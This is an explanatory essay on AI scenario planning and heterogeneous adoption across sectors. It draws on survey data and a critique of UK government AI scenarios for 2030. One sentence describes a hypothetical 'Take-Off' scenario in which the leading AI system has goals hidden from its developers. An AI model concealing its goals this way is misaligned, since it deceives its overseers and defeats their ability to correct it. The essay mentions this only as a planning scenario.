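# Scenarios for advanced AI in which sectors and organisations have different outcomes at the same time

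## Scenarios, forecasts and the assumption of a single outcome

Scenario planning means writing several accounts of how the future could go and working out what to do in each. Military planners and government departments have used it since the 1950s, and large companies since around 1970. In the last few years, governments and research groups have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). A typical AI scenario describes one condition for the whole world, such as businesses adopting AI slowly, AI transforming the economy, or developers losing control of it. But a software company can use AI for most of its coding in the same year that a hospital uses it only to draft letters. A single-outcome scenario gives each outcome one value for the whole economy or world. A heterogeneous scenario gives sectors, organisations or countries different outcomes at the same date.

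### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a structured description of one way the future could go. People use it to prepare for that future, even if they don't think it is the most likely one. A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is, and people can later score it as right or wrong.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how forecasts were scored in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for any other). Lower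 scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% yes scores 0.08 if the incident happens (0.2² + 0.2²) and 1.28 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% every time scores 0.5.

Nobody can do this to a scenario, because a scenario comes without a probability. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected 405 statements of what scenarios are from the planning literature, kept the 77 that were definitions, and used word counts to build a composite definition. It describes a scenario as a plausible narrative about the future and about outside conditions that its users don't control, belonging to a set of meaningfully different scenarios. The definition requires scenarios to differ from one another but doesn't address differences within a single scenario.

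A scenario set is the group of scenarios, usually three to five, that one exercise publishes together. A storyline is the chain of events and causes that leads from the present to a scenario's end date. Some scenarios have no storyline. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, distinguishes "chain" scenarios, which explain how a situation comes about, from "snapshot" scenarios, which only describe it.

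Planners distinguish the scenarios in a set by their critical uncertainties, factors that are both very important and very hard to predict. In *Scenarios*, an account of his years running the planning group at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, Wack (1985) contrasts these with "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later, so planners don't need a set of scenarios to cover it.

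Scenario planners and forecasters have long disagreed about probability. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), planners think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic want to combine the two approaches, as do Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The paper argues that scenarios don't show policymakers which future is more likely, and that forecasting questions are too narrow to be much use alone. It proposes breaking each scenario into observable signals, turning the signals into questions that forecasters can answer, and feeding the probabilities back into the scenarios.

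### Where scenario planning came from

The scenario method began in both the United States and France. According to Bradfield, after the Second World War the US Department of Defense had to choose which weapons to develop without knowing whether they would work, what the political situation would be by the time they were ready, or what other countries would have built. RAND, which then worked for the US Air Force, studied the problem with computer simulation and game theory. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, thought that military plans rested on wishful thinking, and in the 1950s he wrote scenarios of an accidental nuclear war to make the point. In France at about the same time, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre for what he called *la prospective*. Berger thought people could create the future, so his scenarios described futures worth aiming for. French officials used the approach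 in the national economic plan for 1960 to 1965.

Shell brought scenarios into business. In 1965 it introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and, as Wack says, assumed "more of the same". Studies of the year 2000 and then of 1985 suggested that this assumption would fail, because oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, borrowed Kahn's technique. He built four scenarios by combining two critical uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil rules. He was unhappy with the result, because combining obvious uncertainties gave him obvious strategies. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, maintain in their history *Living in the Futures* that two-by-two grids like this one were never core to Shell's practice.

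By September 1972 Wack's group in London had a better set of scenarios. Several included a disruption of oil supply, which the planners placed in 1975, when an oil-price agreement was due for renegotiation. The embargo came in the autumn of 1973. In a study of who foresaw the crisis, Madureira credits Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and the American diplomat James Akins. A forecaster who had put 90% on "disruption in 1975, not before" would have scored very badly. The scenario was still useful to any manager who had thought through what a disruption would mean, although Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 set.

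The oil crisis made scenario planning well known. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government estimate that 85% of the scenario studies in one survey followed or adapted Shell's process. Shell's preference for a few memorable stories about the whole business environment therefore spread widely, probably into AI work too.

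### Three meanings of "one outcome"

The complaint that a scenario "assumes one outcome" can mean three things, and they need different repairs.

Assuming a single outcome can mean writing a single storyline. AI 2027, a detailed story of AI development from 2025, comes close to this, though it splits into two endings. A single storyline offers no alternatives, but the world it describes can be as varied as its author likes, with one country ahead of another, or banks automated and schools unchanged.

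The assumption of a single outcome can also apply within each scenario in a set, so that adoption is slow everywhere in one and transformation happens everywhere in the next. (Adoption here is how widely and deeply organisations use AI, as distinct from what AI can do.) Publishing several scenarios, as the UK government did with its five AI scenarios for 2030, keeps readers from relying on one storyline, but it does not by itself make outcomes vary across sectors and organisations within any of them.

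A single outcome can also be an average across the economy. Suppose an economist expects AI to add 1% to output. If all sectors are the same size, every sector could gain 1%, or one sector in ten could gain 10% and the others nothing. Replacing the 1% with a range of 0.5% to 2% shows uncertainty about the average but not how gains differ between sectors. Wack criticised scenarios that only quantify an obvious uncertainty, such as whether oil would be $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. He called them "first-generation" scenarios and thought they did not help people make decisions.

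### Not knowing the outcome, and outcomes that differ

All three complaints rest on the distinction between uncertainty, which is not knowing which outcome will occur, and variation, which is different outcomes occurring in different places. More information reduces uncertainty, and no uncertainty is left at the end date, but learning more does not remove variation, because variation is a fact about the economy.

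In a hypothetical economy of ten equal sectors, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI transforms all ten and a 50% chance that it transforms none. The expected number of transformed sectors is five (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5), the same as if AI were certain to transform exactly five. A report that gave only the expected number would not distinguish these two cases, even though exactly five transformed sectors is impossible in the first.

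The next step adds workers to the example, using simple, invented numbers. Each sector employs 100 people, a sector that AI transforms loses 30 of them, and each untransformed sector can hire 20.

| | Jobs lost | Openings in untransformed sectors | Workers with nowhere to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: all ten transformed | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Coin flip: none transformed | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Average of the two coin-flip results | 150 | 100 | 150 |
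| Five sectors transformed for certain | 150 | 100 | 50 |

The two economies have the same average number of job losses and openings, but the coin-flip economy leaves three times as many workers stranded on average, because its openings exist only in the future where no one has been displaced. When five sectors are certain to be transformed, the losses and openings occur in the same economy at the same time, so there are openings for 100 of the 150 displaced workers.

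How much this helps depends on whether people can move between sectors. If redundant accountants can't become nurses, the openings don't help them, and the certain case also leaves 150 people without work. The calculation also leaves out new industries and transformed sectors that grow because their prices fall. These would help in both cases, and they could matter most when AI transforms all ten sectors.

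A government would prepare differently for the two economies. In the coin-flip economy it wants money and programmes that, like insurance, it can use quickly across all sectors or never use. If five sectors are certain to change, it wants retraining and help with moving, which it can start now if it knows which five. It may well not know, since there are 252 ways to choose five sectors from ten, so variation between sectors usually comes with uncertainty about which ones will change. Asking about one sector at a time won't show the difference between the two economies. As long as nobody knows which five sectors will change, a hospital manager would put the chance that AI will transform their sector at 50% in both.

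Wack reports that Shell's planners found exploration would have to succeed in every oil province to meet oil demand in 1985. Shell's own staff gave each province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves it needed, and thought there was only a very small chance that all of them would do so at once. The planners still included a scenario in which they all did, nicknamed "three miracles", in the 1972 set to show managers what would have to happen for business as usual to continue.

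AI may be less like oil exploration than this comparison suggests. Finding oil in one province has little to do with finding it in another, whereas many sectors buy from the same few AI developers, so one large improvement could reach all of them together. A single outcome shared by all sectors is therefore a more serious possibility for AI than it was for oil, and planners have to estimate numerically how far sectors move together.

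### What a heterogeneous scenario has to specify

A scenario in which outcomes differ needs three things. The first is a set of units to describe separately, such as sectors, types of organisation or countries. The second is a value for each unit on one or more outcome variables, such as adoption, employment or how much autonomy people allow AI. The third is an account of how what happens in one unit constrains or changes what happens in another.

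Shell's analysis of the oil producers had all three, though Wack didn't use these words. The units were countries. The outcome variables included a country's reserves and its "absorptive capacity", the ability to spend oil income productively. The link was the world market, in which other producers have to make up a shortfall from one. The country-by-country analysis showed that no producer had plenty of both reserves and absorptive capacity. Saudi Arabia had large reserves but little use for more income, while Indonesia badly needed the income but lacked the reserves. The countries able to pump much more therefore had no reason to, and prices would rise. World totals for reserves and spending needs would have hidden this problem.

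For AI, the units might be hospitals, software firms, government departments and AI developers, all in 2030. The links between them matter because outcomes that are believable separately may be incompatible. For example, hospitals can't fully automate diagnosis if the health regulator requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis. Without the links, the scenario is four separate sector reports. The date matters too, because hospitals in 2030 may simply be where software firms were in 2026, in which case the difference is only a delay and hospitals will catch up.

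The main doubt about heterogeneous scenarios is that the detail takes effort and may add no insight. Shell's experience gives this doubt considerable support. When Wack worked on the four French scenarios, he found that describing each in the detail of a normal company plan would almost quadruple the work, for strategies that were already obvious. He later judged the six scenarios of 1972 "far too many". Wilkinson and Kupers record that the sets shrank from six or seven scenarios in the early years to three by the mid-1970s, which tempted managers to pick the middle one, and then to two from 1989, because people could remember two. Four scenarios with ten sectors each would need forty descriptions, more than almost anyone could keep in mind during a board meeting.

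But the producer analysis was detailed too, and it changed the conclusion because its country-by-country detail ruled out some futures. The French detail would only have filled in four branches that everyone could already see. Planners can also show variation with less work than describing every unit. For 1973 the Shell planners drew two patterns of national response to an oil shock, one that relied on markets and one on government intervention, and treated each country as a mixture, with West Germany nearer the first and France nearer the second. They concluded that the shock would hit countries so differently that each operating company would have to respond on its own, and Shell, already decentralised, decentralised further. Wack believed that this helped Shell adjust faster in the turbulent years that followed. He was describing his own work, though, and we can't know how Shell would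 have done without the scenarios.

A reasonable test for whether to treat a sector or organisation separately is whether averaging it with the others would change someone's decision. It would for the government with a retraining budget in the ten-sector economy. An AI supplier that earns the same from every transformed sector expects the same revenue in both cases, so it could use the average if it has enough cash to survive a bad outcome.

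## How far AI outcomes already differ between sectors, organisations and countries

AI use already differs widely between sectors. In early May 2026, 39.7% of US businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, against about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The gap between countries is wider. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, against 5.2% of Romanian firms, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A scenario for 2030 needs to include these gaps only if they matter and are likely to last.

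### What the official figures count

The US figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since November 2025 the bureau has asked whether the business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions", so a shop owner who drafted one advert with a chatbot and a bank that rebuilt its fraud department around AI can both answer yes. Eurostat counts firms that use at least one AI technology but leaves out those with fewer than ten employees, and most US firms are that small. Denmark's 42% therefore isn't comparable with the US average of about 20% in May 2026.

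AI use varies by firm size as well as by sector. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive Census surveys up to early October 2026. Use was highest among firms with 250 or more employees and lowest among those with five to nine. The rate for firms with one to four employees was 23.3%, slightly above the lowest.

| Source and date | What counts as use | A leading group | A lagging group |
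|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, May 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | Information, 39.7% | Retail, about 14% |
| Willison, October 2026 | The same, averaged over six surveys | 250 or more employees, 40.7% | Five to nine employees, 21.1% |
| The Brussels Times, 2025 | At least one AI technology, firms with ten or more employees | Denmark, 42% | Romania, 5.2% |

The definition of AI use affects the measured gaps between sectors as well as the average. Before November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the new wording raised measured use by 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points) and by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points). Those numbers imply increases from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to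 12% in manufacturing. The ratio of measured use between the two sectors therefore fell from nearly five to less than three, though the firms themselves had hardly changed.

Even the ranking of sectors can depend on the measure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from the company Ramp on what firms spend on AI suppliers, and health care came behind manufacturing and retail on that measure in September 2026. Yet in the Census survey ending on 4 October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp's data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, which might explain part of the disagreement, and its customers may not be typical. AI use also varies within sectors. Kent Applied found that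 nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

A planner also has to decide whether to count firms or workers. Allen compared three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In a survey of executives, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right because firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. An AI supplier counting possible customers needs the first figure, while a labour ministry would do better with the second.

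The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* puts business adoption of AI in the winter of 2025–26 at 18.9% in North Carolina and 17.9% nationally, a difference within the margin of error. A national scenario therefore gains little from treating North Carolina separately, at least on adoption.

Adoption also doesn't show how much AI has affected a firm. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a longer Census questionnaire from the same winter and found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on their firm's employment or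 productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports Census answers on jobs: 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. In every sector except information, at least 92% of firms reported no change. Sectors therefore differed much more in adoption than in reported employment effects, and a scenario that uses adoption as a stand-in for job losses would exaggerate the differences between them.

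### Differences inside an organisation and along a production chain

Even a company with access to the best models can get very different results from one task to the next. *Research acceleration* (2026), by ChatGPT developer OpenAI, estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time between August and mid-October when monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The estimate was 25% for writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

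Both figures describe the same company over the same weeks, so law, data access and management culture probably explain little of the gap. Differences between the tasks probably explain more, but OpenAI estimated these rates from work its researchers chose to hand over, and they may hand over harder problems in one area than in another. A scenario about which research jobs remain therefore needs more than one autonomy level for an "AI developer".

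In software more widely, the gains shrink as work moves from writing code to getting people to use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers before and after they adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't adopted it (a matched event study). Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents, but software releases rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the paper found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

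Their explanation is that people still have to do part of the work, and AI is a poor substitute for that part. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this far below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. The standard formula for two equally weighted inputs with this elasticity is

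output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI's work, H is human work, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H doesn't change, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of A would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, and the paper's own model may differ, but the example shows how a huge gain at one stage can sit beside a small gain at the next. The same arithmetic matters for national output.

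Similar tools can also produce opposite results in different settings, as three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 show. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, by Google DeepMind, found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. This is more than a typical year's progress there, and enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without one, and students seldom opened the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered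 final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The trials also differed in the tool, the students' ages, the measure of learning and how much teachers were involved, so their results don't show the effect of AI tutoring in a poor country, a middle school or a university in general. The Tennessee result mostly reflects students not using the tool. I think the trials fairly clearly rule out a scenario in which AI tutors work in every school in 2030.

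### Why adoption is uneven

The most obvious cause is that AI is more capable at some kinds of work than others. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites two tests that gave very different results in March 2026. On a set of professional tasks that took people seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time. On multi-day freelance projects from the Remote Labor Index, the best system matched the human standard on about 4%. Developers have released stronger models since. Capability gaps can also change quickly. OpenAI's estimate for research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents.

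Liability slows adoption even where the model is good enough. If a lawyer or doctor is liable for every error, someone has to check all of the model's work, including the 99% that is right, and the checking uses up much of the saving. Tawil also points to rules that protect licensed professionals. Physical work limits adoption too, since a language model can price a roofing job but can't do the roofing without a robot. Construction and food service rank near the bottom of the Ramp data.

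Firms also differ in what they can do with a model once they have it. A Brookings (2026) briefing guide for an international forum on AI lists good data, skilled staff and capable managers among the conditions for productivity gains. It cites official UK statistics showing that firms in the top tenth for management practices were far more likely to adopt advanced technologies than those in the bottom tenth. Reorganising is also expensive. The researcher McElheran told MIT Sloan that when a firm changes one part of a system, the rest has to change at the same pace or "things start to come unglued". Most AI-using firms in North Carolina had made no operational changes to support their use of AI.

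These causes explain how health care can exceed the US average for AI adoption while few hospitals let AI make decisions. McElheran's examples of AI in health care are scheduling operating rooms and automating billing, where mistakes cost money but seldom harm patients. A scenario with a single adoption figure for hospitals would not show the difference in AI use between the billing office and the ward.

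### Whether the gaps are only delays

Even if these gaps are real, they may be temporary. Retailers may eventually get to where software firms are now, in which case a single-outcome scenario with a slightly later date would be enough. Past technologies and OpenAI's own workforce give this some support. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's engineers had moved most of their AI use to Codex, its coding agent, by December 2025. Legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026 and switched much faster. By June the average engineer produced 99% of their AI output with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85%.

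Early on, whether a gap is growing is weak evidence of whether it will last. Suppose 10% of firms in a leading sector use AI, and the ratio of users to non-users triples every year. One follower sector goes through the same process two years later. Another starts at the same time as the leader but can never get past 40% of firms, perhaps because the rest do work that AI can't help with.

| Year | Leader | Follower, two years late | Gap | Follower, stuck below 40% | Gap |
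|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 | 4% | 6 |
| 1 | 25% | 4% | 21 | 10% | 15 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 40 | 20% | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50 | 30% | 45 |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | 40 | 36% | 54 |

Both gaps widen for three years. In year 4, when the leader is at 90%, the delayed follower starts to catch up, while the other follower falls further behind. The US information sector and Denmark are at about 40%, which puts them before year 2.

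In the European data, too, the gap in AI use widened, barely changed or narrowed depending on how it is measured. According to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), the share of Bulgarian firms using AI rose from 3.6% in 2023 to 6.5% in 2024 and 8.6% in 2025, while the EU average rose from 8.1% to 13.5% and then 20%. In percentage points, the gap more than doubled, from 4.5 to about 11. As a proportion, it barely changed, with Bulgaria's share staying between 43% and 48% of the EU average. Measured in time, Bulgaria caught up somewhat. In 2024 it was more than three years behind, still below the EU's 2021 level of 7.7%, and in 2025 it was about two years behind, just above the EU's 2023 level.

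Elsewhere in Europe, the countries with the highest AI adoption mostly widened their lead in percentage points. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that Denmark gained 14.5 points in 2025, more than any other country, while the EU as a whole gained 6.5. Lithuania, outside the top three, gained 12.5, according to Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025), so the ranking can change. An OECD analysis cited by Brookings found that gaps in business adoption widened across the group's mostly rich member countries in 2023–24, mainly because leaders moved ahead.

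AI use has changed less in US sectors. It did not change significantly in information or finance between December 2025 and May 2026, and it was also steady in many other sectors. Health care's lead over the average business shrank from 2.9 points to 1.8 between the winter and the autumn of 2026. In the survey of workers that Allen used, generative AI use at work grew by 58% in manufacturing over the year to November 2025 and by about 30% in finance. But finance started from a much higher base, so both sectors gained roughly 14 or 15 points and the gap between them stayed about the same.

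The evidence on firm size conflicts. Brookings cites work by the US Small Business Administration that found the gap between small and large firms narrowing. But Census figures for December 2025 to May 2026 show that AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

None of these series is long enough to settle the matter, and the US figures are not directly comparable over time because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 and again in October 2026. The second time, an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. In the first survey with the new wording, measured use fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in health care but by only 0.4 points across all businesses. The larger fall in health care could be noise or confusion about the term. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of about 10% for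 the longer questionnaire, so the firms that answered may not be typical.

A yes-or-no measure of AI use also can't go above 100%, so gaps in it will close once nearly everyone uses some AI, even if some firms use a thousand times more than others. For example, almost all of OpenAI's departments had switched to Codex by the spring, but between November 2025 and June 2026 AI output per person grew about 56-fold in research and 13-fold in legal. Unless the legal department started far ahead of research, which seems unlikely, the gap in how much AI they used widened even as the gap in adoption closed.

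Even a delay can matter a great deal. In the table, a two-year delay puts the follower 50 points behind in year 3, so a government setting a training budget that year faces two very different sectors. But with a delay, the follower's future would look like the leader's past. A planner could predict retail in 2030 by looking at software in 2027 or 2028, which wouldn't work if the follower faced a ceiling.

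The causes are probably a better guide than the trends to which case applies. Skills and data tend to improve with time and money, but a rule that a doctor must sign every diagnosis stays until someone changes it. Firms that see no use for AI are the hardest to classify. In the winter of 2025–26, 56% of US businesses said they did not plan to use AI in the next six months. In North Carolina, the most common reason was that it was "not applicable" to their business, followed by not knowing what AI could do. Some of those firms have no use for AI and others haven't found one yet, but both give the same answer in the survey.

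## How AI strategy exercises build their scenarios

The people who write AI scenarios know that adoption is uneven. In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) reported, as one of its main findings, that barriers would keep adoption uneven in every future it considered, but it gave each of its five scenarios a single adoption score. GO-Science describes its method in enough detail to show at which steps the differences between sectors were lost. Most of the other exercises lose them in similar ways, although a workshop at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) kept more of them.

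### The UK method in 2023

GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023, and published them in April 2025. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

The team first used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertainties about AI up to 2030, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves, how much computing power they would need and how far businesses would build them into their products. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people and businesses use it, and how far countries cooperate.

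This grouping already hid most of the differences between users. GO-Science's uncertainty about "level and distribution of use" covered business use, professional skills, public opinion, misuse and unequal access, among other things, and a single axis then represented all of them.

Next the team reduced each axis to two extremes. At the high end of the use axis, AI is part of many daily routines, businesses sell attractive AI products and tell customers about the AI in them, and the public feels positive. At the low end, the reverse is true. Neither end describes AI that people use constantly but resent, or AI that banks rely on but courts refuse to use. GO-Science called the two-ended axes "an unrealistically binary simplification" but accepted them to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

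Five axes with two extremes each give 32 combinations. GO-Science narrowed these down using morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of the uncertainties' values and removing those that contradict themselves. The team checked whether each pair of extremes from different axes could plausibly exist together, instead of judging each combination as a whole. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four pairs of extremes, so this requires 40 comparisons.

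Each pair of settings that the experts rule out removes several combinations. Suppose, as an invented example, they had decided that weak AI can't be in heavy use. The other three axes can take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings, so this judgement would remove eight combinations. A second judgement, that weak AI can't be very unsafe, would also rule out eight, but the first would already have removed four of them. That would leave 20 of the 32 combinations, whereas GO-Science's real comparisons left 13.

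Experts then voted, though not on which futures were most likely, and GO-Science used the votes to pick five scenarios that were diverse and interesting enough. It also left out any largely favourable world. It wanted scenarios for testing new policies, so it assumed that the UK government would introduce none, and most of its experts thought AI would need government action to go well. Eight combinations passed the consistency check but were not made into scenarios.

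Scenarios that leave out new policy are less useful for describing sectors separately, because rules are one of the main reasons hospitals and software firms use AI differently. If UK policy can't change, a scenario can't have the medical regulator loosening its rules while the financial regulator tightens its own.

In the last stage, the team wrote a narrative for each scenario and put back some of the detail by scoring each uncertainty from 1 to 5. For example, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, while "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for both.

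### The 2026 update

GO-Science replaced these scenarios in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it developed with the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced AI) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team decided that the five uncertainties still covered the main questions, but it rewrote the evidence and narratives and added labour displacement as a sixth. The 2023 scenarios had included displacement in the axis for use, which confused how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. The survey evidence supports separating the two, since most US firms that use AI report no effect on their employment.

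The scores run from 1, the lowest outcome that GO-Science thought plausible for 2030, to 5, the highest. Even AI with a capability score of 1 is much better than the AI of early 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
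| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while companies remove them in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work, and the leading system has goals hidden from its developers.

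In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The 2023 set included a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, that combined very capable AI with little use. GO-Science says its scenarios generally assume that better AI gets more use, because reliability creates uses and trust. It also warns that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is limited or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers remain.

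Such barriers are strong in some sectors and weak in others, so very capable AI is likely to make the differences between sectors more obvious. But a department that tests a policy against all five scenarios will never test it against a case where AI can do most office work but large parts of the economy barely use it.

### One adoption score for banks and hospitals

In the Slow Burn narrative, adoption happens mainly in "well-resourced, digital-native firms" in finance, technology, professional services and life sciences. Public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care, education and criminal justice. The largest effects on jobs are in software engineering, customer service and accountancy, while health and education lose few jobs. A reader could sketch a rough heterogeneous scenario from this, with finance and software in one group and public services in another. But GO-Science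 gives the whole scenario a single adoption score of 1, shown as one point on its summary chart.

GO-Science's adoption axis combines how much organisations use AI, how evenly use is spread and how freely the AI can act. These can change separately, so a single score is more of a problem than it would be if it measured only how much organisations use AI. At the bottom of the axis, use is regular but skewed towards certain tasks and sectors, and AI's autonomy is significantly limited. At the top, AI is embedded throughout the economy and has a lot of autonomy.

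Open Frontier, which scores 3, illustrates the problem. In its narrative, digital-native sectors do most of the adopting and often give AI significant autonomy, while many other organisations are slow to adapt. An economy in which every sector used AI moderately, under moderate supervision, would presumably also score 3. With four sectors of equal size and invented scores, the two economies might look like this:

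| | Banks | Software firms | Hospitals | Schools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed economy | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Even economy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two economies have the same average, but neither a regulator nor a health department could use it to plan. A regulator that wanted to inspect AI acting with little supervision would find two sectors where it could do so in the skewed economy and none in the even one. A health department planning to train doctors to check AI's work would have plenty to do in the even economy and little in the skewed one.

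Adoption can also be uneven in a scenario with the highest score. Transformation Economy has an adoption score of 5, which by definition means AI throughout the economy. But in its narrative, organisations and countries adopt AI at different speeds, which causes sudden shifts in economic power between them.

The full narratives show many of these differences, and some connect one sector to another. In the outlook for Transformation Economy to 2040, for example, displaced workers move into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages. But the scores are the easiest part to compare across scenarios, so a team in a hurry will probably use them.

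### Mixing scenarios and writing sector versions

GO-Science says its scenarios are not predictions and doesn't estimate their likelihood. It also says they are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. Readers could take this as permission to put different sectors in different scenarios, for example banks in Transformation Economy and hospitals in Slow Burn.

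Those two scenarios can't exist side by side as written, because AI can do most remote work in Transformation Economy but not in Slow Burn, and banks and hospitals buy from the same developers. Of the six axes, capability, the distribution of AI development and global cooperation are the same for all UK sectors, while adoption and labour displacement can differ between them. Security is partly shared, because everyone uses similar models, and partly local, because some organisations defend themselves better. A consistent mixture could, for example, set capability at 3 for everyone, and adoption at 5 for banks and 1 for hospitals.

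GO-Science kept its scenarios broad so that the whole government could use them, and it encourages policy teams to write sector versions by asking what each scenario would mean for their area. The Department of Health and Social Care has done this. It treated high AI capability as given, because it saw the strategic question as how the UK health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, and it reinterpreted the other uncertainties for health. Adoption, for example, became the depth of AI use across the system and the risk of depending on one supplier. The department then extended three of the five scenarios further into the future and examined what each would mean for patients, staff, the care system and equity. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies, among others, to check the results.

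The department chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, all of which have high adoption. It left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two in which the public resists some uses of AI in health care. The department kept adoption as a separate uncertainty, so it may have considered resistance anyway, but its starting material did not include a world in which AI is very capable and hospitals hardly use it.

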